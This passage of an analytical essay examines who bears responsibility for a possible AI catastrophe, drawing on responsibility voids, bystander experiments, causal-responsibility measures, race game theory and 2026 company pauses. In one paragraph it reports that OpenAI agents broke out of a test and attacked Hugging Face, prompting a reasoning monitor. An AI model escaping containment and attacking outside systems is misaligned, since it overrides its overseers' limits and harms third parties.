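Braham and van Hees have also proved that when there are at least three possible outcomes, a set of rules that never allows voids or fragmentation must have a dictator, meaning a person who can force any of the outcomes whatever the others do. Any arrangement in which people share power over such outcomes will therefore sometimes leave responsibility missing or divided. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens, and some of the features that nobody is responsible for might be trivial, but it gives the defenders of agentless stories some support. Nobody is a dictator over the world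 economy, so a story in which every actor is responsible for all of the catastrophe would be suspicious. However, when responsibility is divided, people are still responsible for parts of the outcome, and Braham and van Hees think it is better to accept fragmentation than voids. The main disadvantage of fragmentation is that outsiders find it hard to tell who is responsible for what, and people who want to avoid blame can dispute how much weight each part deserves.

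The two researchers once argued that voids are unlikely in committees. They now find those arguments unconvincing for less formal kinds of interaction, and the AI race is one of these. In *Responsibility Voids and Cooperation*, Duijf (2018) uses "void" to mean a mismatch between the blame a group deserves and the blame its members deserve, and he argues that competitive situations contain none. This is less comforting than it sounds. If the members were justified in acting as competitors, they were not a group in the relevant sense, so there is no collective blame to distribute and the result is a tragedy. If they were not justified, the blame belongs to those who treated a common problem as a competition. Who is to blame for the outcome of an AI race, if anyone, therefore depends largely on whether the companies and governments were right to see themselves as rivals.

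Duijf does find voids among people who are trying to cooperate, such as two footballers who have no time to signal whether a pass will go left or right. An agreement, or an option that is obvious to both, can close such a void. The two friends could likewise have settled on a place when they made the appointment. They may be at fault for forgetting to do so, even if they are blameless for choosing the wrong place.

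### What bystanders do

*Diffusion of responsibility* is a psychological effect in which a person feels less bound to act when others could act too. As the name suggests, people often feel as though responsibility were a fixed quantity divided among everyone who shares it, but this is doubtful as a theory of what they owe. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* gives the example of two assassins who independently shoot a mayor, when either bullet would have killed her. Each is fully responsible for her death, even though the other also shot her.

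*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) provides the best-known evidence for the effect. The research was prompted by the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which newspapers reported 38 people had watched without helping. Historians have since found that report badly exaggerated, but the experiment doesn't depend on it.

Darley and Latané asked university students to discuss the problems of college life over an intercom, each alone in a small room, supposedly to spare everyone embarrassment. The other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned early on that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, asked for help, made choking sounds and went quiet. The researchers varied how many other people each student believed were listening, and measured how long the student took to leave the room and tell someone.

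| Other listeners besides the student | Students who reported it before the seizure ended | Students who reported it within six minutes | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 100% | 52 seconds |
| One | 62% | 85% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 31% | 62% | 166 seconds |

The students couldn't see or hear how the others were reacting, so they could not have taken their cue from other people's calm. The likely cause was simply their belief that others were available. Those who stayed in their rooms didn't seem indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. The exact percentages are less reliable than the trend because the groups were small, with 13, 26 and 13 students in the first, second and third conditions.

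Later research has confirmed the effect but made it look less grim. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer et al., 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect. It was weaker when the bystanders knew one another and in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because people recognise these faster. It was stronger when the other bystanders were actors told to do nothing, which suggests that some laboratory studies exaggerate the effect's strength outside the laboratory.

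Philpot and colleagues (2020), in *Would I Be Helped?*, examined security camera footage of 219 public disputes in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. At least one bystander intervened in about nine cases out of ten, and intervention was more likely when more people were present. Philpot and colleagues measured the chance that anybody helps, so their results do not refute Darley and Latané, who measured the chance that a given person does.

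In the original study, a student alone had an 85% chance of reporting the seizure before it ended. Each student's chance fell to 62% in a group of two and 31% in a group of five. If the students decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it is about 86% for two students and 84% for five. The victim is about equally well off in all three cases, although each student in the larger group is much less likely to help.

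That is only true because one report is enough. If the victim needed three of the five people to act, and each had a 31% chance of acting, the chance of getting enough help would be about 18%. It would be about 97% if each person behaved as if they were alone. A race between AI companies is more like this case if several companies must act to stop it, as in the industry of ten, where four have to hold back. The same reluctance to act could be disastrous there, even though it does little harm when one person's help is enough.

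It is uncertain how far the experiments apply to company directors and ministers. The students were strangers who had a few minutes to react and nothing to gain from staying in their rooms, whereas the heads of AI companies know one another, have years to think, and make money while they wait. The experiments also didn't test whether reading a story without a villain makes people feel less responsible or blame others less.

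### One problem without the other

The problem of many hands is about who is responsible, while diffusion of responsibility is about how responsible people feel. Either can occur alone, but they often occur together. Thompson observes that when many people are involved, those who bear some responsibility are less likely to notice it, and others are less likely to hold them to it.

The seizure experiment shows diffusion of responsibility without the problem of many hands. If the emergency had been real and all five students had stayed in their rooms, responsibility would be easy to assign. Each heard the seizure, could have fetched help alone, and was free to leave the room. Each would be to blame for not fetching help, however strongly they felt that it was somebody else's job.

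*Being implicated* describes a case of the opposite kind. An earthquake has trapped a man under a beam, and three passers-by hear him calling. Each is unaware of the other two and walks on because the site is dirty and the weather is bad. Two people were needed to lift the beam and get him to a hospital. Diffusion can't explain their behaviour, since each believes she is the only one who can hear him. Yet it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible for his death, because he would still have died if she alone had stopped. Thompson's advice to describe the outcome precisely is useful here, because all three are clearly to blame for the more specific wrong of ignoring him.

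The two problems need different remedies. Diffusion is less likely when a particular person knows the job is hers, which is why first-aid instructors teach people to point at one bystander and tell him to call an ambulance. That wouldn't have saved the man under the beam, because one willing passer-by wasn't enough and someone had to bring two together. Likewise, persuading the head of one AI company that she is personally responsible might change what she does without stopping the others.

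A company in an AI race may reason differently from a bystander. The student in the experiment could stay in his room because he assumed that somebody else would help. The company is more likely to assume that somebody else will do the wrong thing anyway, and to conclude that it might as well go first.

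## The excuse that someone else would have done it

A company that expects its rivals to release a dangerous system anyway can use that expectation to excuse releasing one itself. Thompson calls this the *excuse from alternative cause*: "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." He thinks it is more common in official life than in private life because it is more likely to be true there. An organisation can usually find another official to sign the same order.

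Everybody in an agentless story seems to have this excuse. If the Production Web would end the same way no matter who carried out its steps, as Critch believes, each developer can cite the story in its own defence.

### A test that clears everybody

The usual way to start deciding who caused something is the *but-for test*, which counts an action as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test works well for the unlit stairs, since the visitor would not have fallen if the caretaker had changed the bulb. It fails when there are more contributions than the outcome needs. Suppose five AI laboratories each deploy a dangerous system, and any one deployment is enough to cause a disaster. If any one of them had held back, the disaster would still have happened because of the other four, so by the but-for test none of the five caused it.

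Thompson objects that the excuse defeats itself. A person who uses it points to others who would have acted instead. But if the excuse is valid, each of them can use it too, which leaves nobody to point to.

Thompson shows that anyone who accepts the excuse from one of the five laboratories must accept it from all of them. The disaster would then be nobody's doing, although each laboratory did something sufficient to cause it. Most people would sooner give up the but-for test than accept that conclusion. This doesn't quite prove the excuse wrong, because a laboratory could stop mentioning its rivals and claim that the disaster was going to happen anyway, and Braham and van Hees accept that there are outcomes for which nobody is responsible.

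Thompson adopts a revised criterion from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. An action also counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other action been sufficient to produce it. Each of the five laboratories meets this criterion, because the disaster would have depended on its deployment if the other four had not deployed, so all five are causes.

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the same idea into the *NESS test*, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Braham and van Hees use this test to decide whether somebody contributed to an outcome. It also works where no single contribution is enough, as in the industry of ten companies, where the production web needs seven of them.

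Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, complains that the NESS test never defines "sufficient". In one of his examples, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. David killed her, yet the poisoning and the drinking seem sufficient for her death, which would make Claire a cause too. Wright answers that Pamela also had to be alive when the poison took effect. Halpern asks where such additions end, since one could also require that she was not immune and that nobody gave her an antidote. He prefers to write down a model first, with a variable for each relevant event and equations for how they affect one another, and then ask what caused what.

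The example also shows the difference between doing something and being about to do it. Claire tried to kill Pamela but did not kill her. Similarly, if one laboratory's system causes a disaster before any rival has deployed, the rivals who were about to deploy did not cause it, however reckless their plans were.

Showing that someone contributed to a wrong doesn't settle how much the contribution matters. Katz argues that buying from a company that does wrong contributes causally to the wrong, even when so many others are buying that one purchase makes no difference. Katz accepts that a deeper question remains, because each purchase contributes so little.

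### Degrees of responsibility

In their well-known 2004 paper *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern tried to quantify such contributions. They assign a *degree of responsibility* of 0 to an actor who did not cause the outcome and 1/(k+1) to one who did, where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that actor.

Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If Mr B wins 11–0, a voter could have changed the result only if five others had switched sides first, making the vote 6–5. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If Mr B wins 6–5, each of his six supporters could have defeated him alone, so their k is 0 and their degree is 1. The five who voted against him have a degree of 0.

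Any one of the five laboratories would make the difference only if the other four held back, so k is 4 and each laboratory's degree of responsibility is 1/5.

Chockler and Halpern suggest that engineers could use the same number to measure how well a system tolerates faults. A component with a degree of 1 is critical, because the system fails if that component fails. If three components can each do a job, each has a degree of 1/3, and the system survives the loss of any two. Likewise, the laboratories' degree of 1/5 means that the disaster would still happen if any four of them held back. Critch's robust processes are fault-tolerant in this sense, so they would still produce a catastrophe if some participants held back.

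The number therefore largely measures how replaceable an actor is. According to the excuse, a replaceable actor has no responsibility, but on Chockler and Halpern's measure, being replaceable reduces an actor's responsibility without ever removing it, as long as the actor was a cause.

The reduction is also less certain when the replacements never acted. Chockler and Halpern borrow an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's gets there first. In a model that records whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1, because one can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit it, and then the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws. Somebody might object that Billy never misses, so one can't suppose that he throws and misses. One must then suppose that he doesn't throw, and this one change lowers Suzy's degree to 1/2. Suppose that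 one laboratory deploys and the other four would have done so if it hadn't. Its degree is 1 if one may hold fixed that the others did not deploy, and 1/5 if one must first change the plans of all four.

### Putting governments into the model

Suppose the model also includes a government that could have stopped all five laboratories from deploying by banning it. With nothing else changed, a ban would have prevented the disaster, so k is 0 and the government's degree of responsibility is 1. Each laboratory's degree is still 1/5, because the disaster depends on it only if the other four hold back separately. A ban can't replace those four changes, because it would stop the fifth laboratory too.

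Now suppose one government has authority over three of the laboratories and another has authority over two. Each could have prevented the disaster only if the other had also imposed a ban. That condition is one change, so each government has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

The laboratories' numbers change too. For one of the three under the first government to make the difference, its two domestic rivals must hold back, which takes two changes. The two foreign laboratories take only one, because a single ban stops both. So k is 3 and the degree is 1/4. For a laboratory under the second government, one domestic rival must hold back and the first government must impose a ban. So k is 2 and the degree is 1/3. Other arrangements give other results:

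| Who is in the model | Each government | Each laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Five laboratories and no government | not in the model | 1/5 |
| One government over all five | 1 | 1/5 |
| Two governments, over three and two | 1/2 | 1/4 for each of the three, 1/3 for each of the two |
| Two governments, over four and one | 1/2 | 1/5 for each of the four, 1/2 for the one |
| Five governments, over one each | 1/5 | 1/5 |

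The laboratories do exactly the same thing in every row. The numbers in a row don't have to add up to 1, since they are not shares of a fixed total.

An actor's degree of responsibility depends as much on the rules of the model as on which actors are in it. If one laboratory could defy a ban in the model with one government, a single ban would stop only its four rivals, and the defiant laboratory's degree would be 1/2 instead of 1/5. If laboratories could move freely between a hundred countries willing to host them, a ban would work only if all hundred governments imposed it, and each government's degree would be 1/100. Critch's version 1c, in which some countries relax their rules to attract companies, is closer to this last model. If the story instead included an international conference with the power to ban deployment everywhere, the conference's degree would be 1.

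Halpern points out that if a model has no variable for smoking, nobody can use it to conclude that smoking caused a patient's cancer. Anyone who tells a story about an AI catastrophe also chooses what to include, and if the story leaves out governments, readers can't use it to work out what governments could have prevented.

Halpern regards this dependence on the model as an advantage. He imagines a drunk eighteen-year-old who dies in a car crash. Most people blame the drink, but a road engineer might look at the sharp bend, a politician at the legal drinking age, and a psychologist at the young man's recent break-up. All of them may learn something useful. Halpern thinks people who disagree about causes should argue about which model represents the world better. For agentless stories, they would have to ask whether real governments are more like the one that could stop all five laboratories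 or like one of the hundred that could not stop any by itself, and the formula can't be used to settle that question.

It also gives a modeller no rule for whom to leave out. In another of Halpern's examples, Billy is ill and his doctor fails to treat him, but so do 99 other doctors. Halpern avoids blaming all hundred by adding information about what is normal. A doctor normally treats the patients assigned to her and not other people's, so only Billy's own doctor caused his continued illness. A government with a legal duty to inspect AI laboratories resembles Billy's doctor, while a government with no laboratories on its territory is more like the other 99. Halpern admits that a modeller who is free to choose what counts as normal can make any claim about causes come out false.

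### What the number leaves out

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew. In their example, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet, and none of them knows who has it. After they shoot, the one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the other nine have 0, although all ten did the same thing with the same knowledge. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility an actor should expect to have, given what the actor believes beforehand. If each marksman thinks the live bullet is equally likely to be in any of the rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

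Suppose a laboratory doesn't know how many of its four rivals will deploy and gives each an independent 80% chance. Its degree of responsibility ranges from 1/5 if they all deploy to 1 if none does. Its degree of blame is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities, which is almost exactly 1/4. If the laboratory is certain that its own system is harmless, its degree of blame is 0. But one can also calculate the degree of blame from what the laboratory should have believed. Chockler and Halpern make this point about a doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure, although the danger is documented in the medical literature.

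Even the degree of blame does not measure fault. Chockler and Halpern write that President Truman was partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that whether he acted wrongly also depends on his alternatives and their likely results. Their definitions deliberately leave out alternatives and intentions. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) notes that they also leave out utility, roughly how good or bad the possible outcomes are. A laboratory that spent years on safety before deploying can therefore have the same degree of blame as one that did no safety work.

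A more serious problem is that each actor's degree of responsibility shrinks as the number of actors grows. If Mr B wins 1001–0, each voter's degree is 1/501. If a sixth laboratory deploys, the degree of each of the original five falls from 1/5 to 1/6, although none of them has behaved any better. With five hundred laboratories, each would have a degree of 1/500 for a disaster it would have caused alone if the others had stayed out.

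This can give odd results, as it does for the two assassins who shoot the mayor. If either bullet alone would have killed her, each assassin has a degree of 1/2. If it took both bullets, each has a degree of 1, because she would have survived if either had not fired. So an assassin whose bullet was enough to kill her gets a lower number than one whose bullet was not. The degree is a sensible measure of how far the death depended on each shot, but a poor guide to how much punishment each assassin deserves.

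Halpern himself calls the definition naive. He mentions an alternative, 1/2<sup>k</sup>, which would reduce each of the five laboratories' responsibility to 1/16, and other versions that give some actors more weight than others. The exact fractions therefore don't mean much. But under both 1/(k+1) and 1/2<sup>k</sup>, any actor who could have stopped the disaster alone gets a 1, and every laboratory that helped to cause it gets more than 0.

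### Beans, votes and sets of acts

Glover (2003) examines the excuse without trying to measure responsibility. In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish version of his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, he discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else would take the job if he didn't. Glover observes that a hired killer or a police torturer could say the same. Yet he finds the argument hard to answer, especially for *consequentialists*, who judge actions by their results.

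Part of Glover's answer concerns harms that come in degrees. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are having lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate. They feel some guilt, so the next week each bandit instead takes a single bean from every plate. Each plate holds a hundred beans, and nobody can notice the loss of one. Each bandit therefore believes that he has harmed no one, though the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before. Glover concludes that tiny harms must count as fractions of the total, so if a hundred acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act counts as a hundredth of it. He calls this the *principle of divisibility*.

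This fits "Gradual Disempowerment" rather well. In that story people lose their influence little by little, and a ministry that replaces a few more of its clerks with software is like someone taking one more bean. It fits the five laboratories badly, because their disaster either happens or doesn't. Glover calls this an *absolute threshold* and gives an election as his example. He concedes that, apart from side effects, a consequentialist who knows for certain that her vote won't affect the result has no reason to cast it. Kagan (2011) describes the same difficulty in general terms, as one where the results are bad if enough people act but it seems to make no difference what any one of them does.

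It is hard, however, to be certain that someone else would have done it. Glover notes that the case for voting gets stronger as the result becomes less certain. If each of a laboratory's four rivals has an independent 80% chance of deploying, there is a 1 in 625 chance that none of them will, in which case the disaster happens only if this laboratory deploys. If the disaster would kill eight billion people, holding back saves almost 13 million lives on average. The laboratory would have to be very sure that a rival would deploy before that number became negligible. But the calculation also assumes that the rivals decide independently. If one of them would certainly step in, holding back makes no difference and the excuse holds.

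People often respond to excuses by asking what would happen if everybody did the same. Glover, drawing on an argument by the philosopher David Lyons, doesn't think this helps, because the answer depends on how the action is described. It would be terrible if every scientist worked on chemical weapons. But the scientist's action, fully described, is taking a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take. If everyone in that position did the same, there would be no more weapons than before.

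Derek Parfit instead argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act which harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm somebody. Neither of the mayor's two assassins makes her worse off than she would otherwise have been, but together they do. To avoid including innocent people, Parfit defined the group that does the harm as the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. A passer-by isn't in the group, because the two assassins could have prevented the harm by themselves by not shooting.

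Parfit's view deals with the five laboratories more directly than Glover's does. The smallest group that could have prevented the disaster is all five, so each deployment belongs to a harmful set, and it doesn't matter that no single deployment was necessary for the disaster. The view is harder to apply to the industry of ten, because any four companies could have kept the web from becoming unstoppable. There are 210 such groups, so there is no single smallest one. One could blame every company that belongs to at least one of these groups, but that means blaming all ten.

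Parfit's view also leaves consequentialists with the practical question of what a laboratory would achieve by holding back. If it knows that its four rivals will deploy, joining them may be wrong, but holding back will save nobody.

### Taking the job before someone worse does

Being replaceable is sometimes a good reason to do something else. In another of Parfit's examples, a hundred miners are trapped underground, and it takes four people to raise the lift. Five are available, and one of them could save ten people elsewhere by herself. She should go, because the other four will save the miners.

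A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can reason similarly. If somebody will build dangerous AI systems anyway, the developer may do some good by taking the place of somebody worse. Suppose five careless developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 41%. If a careful developer with a 2% chance replaces one of them, that chance falls to about 36%.

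But if the careful developer joins the other five without replacing anyone, the total rises to about 42%. Replacing a careless developer doesn't help either if the competition makes the remaining four hurry and raises their individual chances from 10% to 12%, because the total is then back to about 41%. These percentages are invented, but they show that the developer would have to know whether it had displaced a rival, how much safer it was, and how the others had reacted.

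Glover considers a similar case in which the scientist takes the weapons job so that he can work as slowly as possible without being fired. He doesn't rule this out, but he lists several drawbacks. The scientist will have to deceive his employers every day, and may find it hard to stay honest in the rest of his life. He could have done useful research instead. Taking the job may also make such work more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion. If he refused on principle, he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite.

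Glover admits that these side effects aren't always decisive. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might have good reason to accept the job. Glover adds that it could matter enormously if somebody like Bertrand Russell refused to go along with everyone else. A leading AI company is more like Russell than like the obscure scientist, because its competitors, investors and regulators watch what it does.

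Glover also describes *spirals*, in which one person's choice influences others, whose choices influence still more people. When people start selling a currency, for instance, confidence in it drops, so more people sell. A careful developer could start a spiral by entering the field if rivals speed up in response, or could start one in the other direction by refusing to enter. He warns that it is very hard to predict where a spiral will begin or how fast it will go.

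Some people would refuse to take part whatever the calculation showed. Gardner, a legal philosopher, describes a part of morality that requires people to keep their own hands clean, even of wrongs that will happen anyway. Glover discusses a similar principle from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture: let the lie come into the world, but not through me. He admires people who live by it but doubts that it is always right, since their refusal to take part may harm others. If the careful developer would reduce the risk from 41% to 36%, its refusal would mean a great many more deaths on average.

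A developer can't consistently defend the same decision with both the argument from displacement and the excuse that someone else would have done it. If it claims to have displaced a worse developer, it is saying that its choice made an important difference, which the excuse denies. If the disaster will happen whoever builds the systems, a careful developer can't prevent it by taking part. But if careful developers can prevent it, it matters who builds the systems and how, so a developer can't defend a reckless release by saying that someone else would have made it.

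## The excuses of competitive pressure and ignorance

A developer that no longer claims someone else would have done it can still say that competition left it no choice, or that it didn't know what would happen. If either excuse is good, it weakens the complaint's premise that some developers and states could have acted and knew enough to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI both cited competitive pressure in 2026, and both also slowed down for a while, which provides some evidence about how good the competition excuse is.

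### What "I had no choice" usually means

Thompson advises against taking officials literally when they say they had no choice. They usually mean that they didn't choose which options they had. He compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or let the ship sink. The captain still chooses how to respond to a storm he didn't choose, and the owners can ask whether he chose well. Anyone who praises or blames him has to work out which alternatives he realistically had.

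Thompson's modern example is offshore oil drilling. Regulators may have had to let companies drill in deep water, which is riskier, but they had the authority to make those companies spend correspondingly more on safety. The excuse that they had to allow it can therefore hold for the drilling itself but not for the lack of extra precautions.

The same distinction applies to an AI company that can't stop training without falling behind its competitors, since it may still be able to keep up while training more carefully. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then announced a monitoring system meant to alert staff within 30 minutes when a model's reasoning looks suspicious. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*, the system needs 20% more computing power.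 OpenAI evidently thought it could use that extra computing power and still compete.

The captain also has a better excuse than most companies would. He gives up property to save lives, whereas a company that releases a dangerous system risks lives to protect its market share. To claim the same excuse, the company would have to show that holding back is dangerous too.

### Two kinds of race

Two simple games from economics lead to different conclusions about the excuse of competitive pressure. In both, two firms decide separately whether to hold back or race. The first number in each cell is the payoff for the firm on the left, and the second is its rival's. The numbers are invented and stand for everything the firms care about, including their own survival.

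The first game is a *prisoner's dilemma*:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Firm races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds back, the firm gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If the rival races, the firm gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better by one point either way, so holding back is irrational for a firm that cares only about its own payoff. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back. A promise from the rival wouldn't help, because a firm that believed it would still gain by racing.

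The second game is a *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Firm races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only the value of racing alone has changed. It is worth 3 instead of 5, perhaps because the managers believe that a system built in a hurry could ruin them as well. A firm in this game wants to do whatever its rival does. If the chance that the rival holds back is p, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 2p + 1, so holding back is better whenever p is above one half. The firm needs assurance that its rival will hold back, but it has no reason to break an agreement that it expects the rival to keep.

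The more firms there are, the harder it is to assure each one that the others will hold back. Suppose there are five firms, and a firm benefits from restraint only if all five hold back. If the firms decide independently, each of a firm's four rivals must be about 84% likely to hold back for there to be a 50% chance that all four do.

Even in the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs don't show that the firm was forced to race. It loses one point by holding back, and that point could stand for a slightly worse quarter or for bankruptcy. The case for racing also depends on the firms meeting only once. If they expect to keep meeting, and each will race forever after the other has raced once, holding back is the better policy if the chance of another round is at least one in four. AI companies compete over one model after another, but if they believe that the winner of the next round will win for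 good, the prospect of later rounds gives them no reason to hold back.

Governments and the firms themselves can change the payoffs. If a government takes 2 points from any firm that races, racing in the first table earns 3 against a rival that holds back and −1 against one that races. Holding back is then better in both cases, as it would be with any fine above 1 point. The firms could also sign a contract with penalties, although antitrust law may prevent this. In the stag hunt, credible inspection might be enough without a fine. So a firm that pleads competitive pressure should be able to say what it did to change the game. If it lobbied against a rule that would have bound its rivals too, the absence of that rule is a weak excuse.

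People in the industry have described both games. Shantanu Jain, who works at OpenAI, described something like a prisoner's dilemma. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*, he thinks it is by default in the interest of each company and country to accelerate as hard as possible, even if that is bad for humanity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded more like a player in a stag hunt. Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat* cites a Bloomberg report that Altman told employees the company was open to slowing down but worried that competitors wouldn't want to coordinate. Such statements are weak evidence of which game a firm is in, since a firm in a prisoner's dilemma gains by sounding like one in a stag hunt if this persuades its rivals to hold back.

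### Anthropic's dropped pledge

The clearest case of a company pleading competitive pressure in writing is Anthropic's February 2026 change to its safety policy. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 (2026) separated what the company plans to do whatever others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and said that Anthropic could not commit to following the recommendations on its own.

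Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The sea captain would need this kind of argument, that holding back also endangers the ship. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* more bluntly that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

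However, Anthropic adds that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it was excusing itself in advance. Anthropic (2026), the announcement of the new version, also says that the company had put its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in place alone and at reasonable cost. Anthropic expected that some safeguards needed at higher levels of capability might be impossible without help. For example, a RAND report had called protection against theft by the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". That is a real limit on what a company can do, but Anthropic could have complied with the old pledge by not training the model.

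An appendix to version 3.0 contains something close to a stag hunter's strategy. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it can too. In a close race with even one careless competitor, neither commitment applies. The second condition is demanding because it covers every close competitor, and assurance is harder to get among five firms than between two. Anthropic also has to judge the evidence itself, and says it will often have too little information to be sure which scenario it is in.

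Critics and employees disagree about how much Anthropic had promised. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an employee writing in a personal capacity points out that the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers made no similar commitments. The employee grants that readers could easily have thought the promise was binding, and holds Anthropic responsible for that impression. A commenter on the same post on the forum LessWrong recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

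However binding it was, the pledge gave rivals some reason to expect restraint, which is valuable in a stag hunt. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. Anthropic withdrew the pledge because rivals might race, and the withdrawal gave those rivals slightly more reason to expect a race.

### The pauses of 2026

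In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,171 of them signed. They wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing it. They did not ask for a pause, and they disagreed about how the tools would work. In a comment beside his signature, John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like companies to start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

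Some of the signatories had a great deal of power over the pace they were worried about. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. A junior engineer who signs can truthfully say that the decision isn't hers, but Amodei could say only that slowing down alone would put Anthropic at a disadvantage.

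Within three weeks, OpenAI did slow down alone. On 18 August it disclosed that it had halted *reinforcement learning*, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and it gave no date for resuming it. Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

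The next month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with employee-like access, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators could provide the assurance that a stag hunt needs, though they don't change what anyone gains by racing.

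Anthropic went further at the end of November. It had delayed *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident caused the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and said it had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than a hundred others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

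These decisions count against the claim that competition makes any unilateral slowdown impossible, because both companies chose to give up weeks of progress. Anthropic's delay is the better evidence, because OpenAI acted just after its own agents had attacked another company, when carrying on would have been embarrassing and perhaps legally risky. Investors did not visibly punish Anthropic, which had been listed on the stock market for less than two weeks. Its shares rose on the day of the announcement, although Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

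Tech Trenches doubts that the delay matters much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one, and the company decides when its own safety work is good enough. It had also released new versions of two of its models on 9 November, so customers noticed little. Delaying a future model may cost a company much less than withdrawing a product that already earns money.

The pauses are even weaker evidence about whether a company could stop for a year. The damage from waiting probably doesn't grow evenly with time. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead loses about half of it by waiting six weeks. If it waits a year while its rivals keep their pace, it ends up nine months behind and may have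 lost the customers and staff it would need to catch up.

In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for alignment research. That is about nine to seventeen times as long as Anthropic's delay.

A second measure that Anthropic announced in November shows the same gap. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous systems. The voluntary waits would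 then add up to 84 days, and the legal ones to between 360 and 540. Even these totals overstate the delay, since researchers can do other useful work while they wait.

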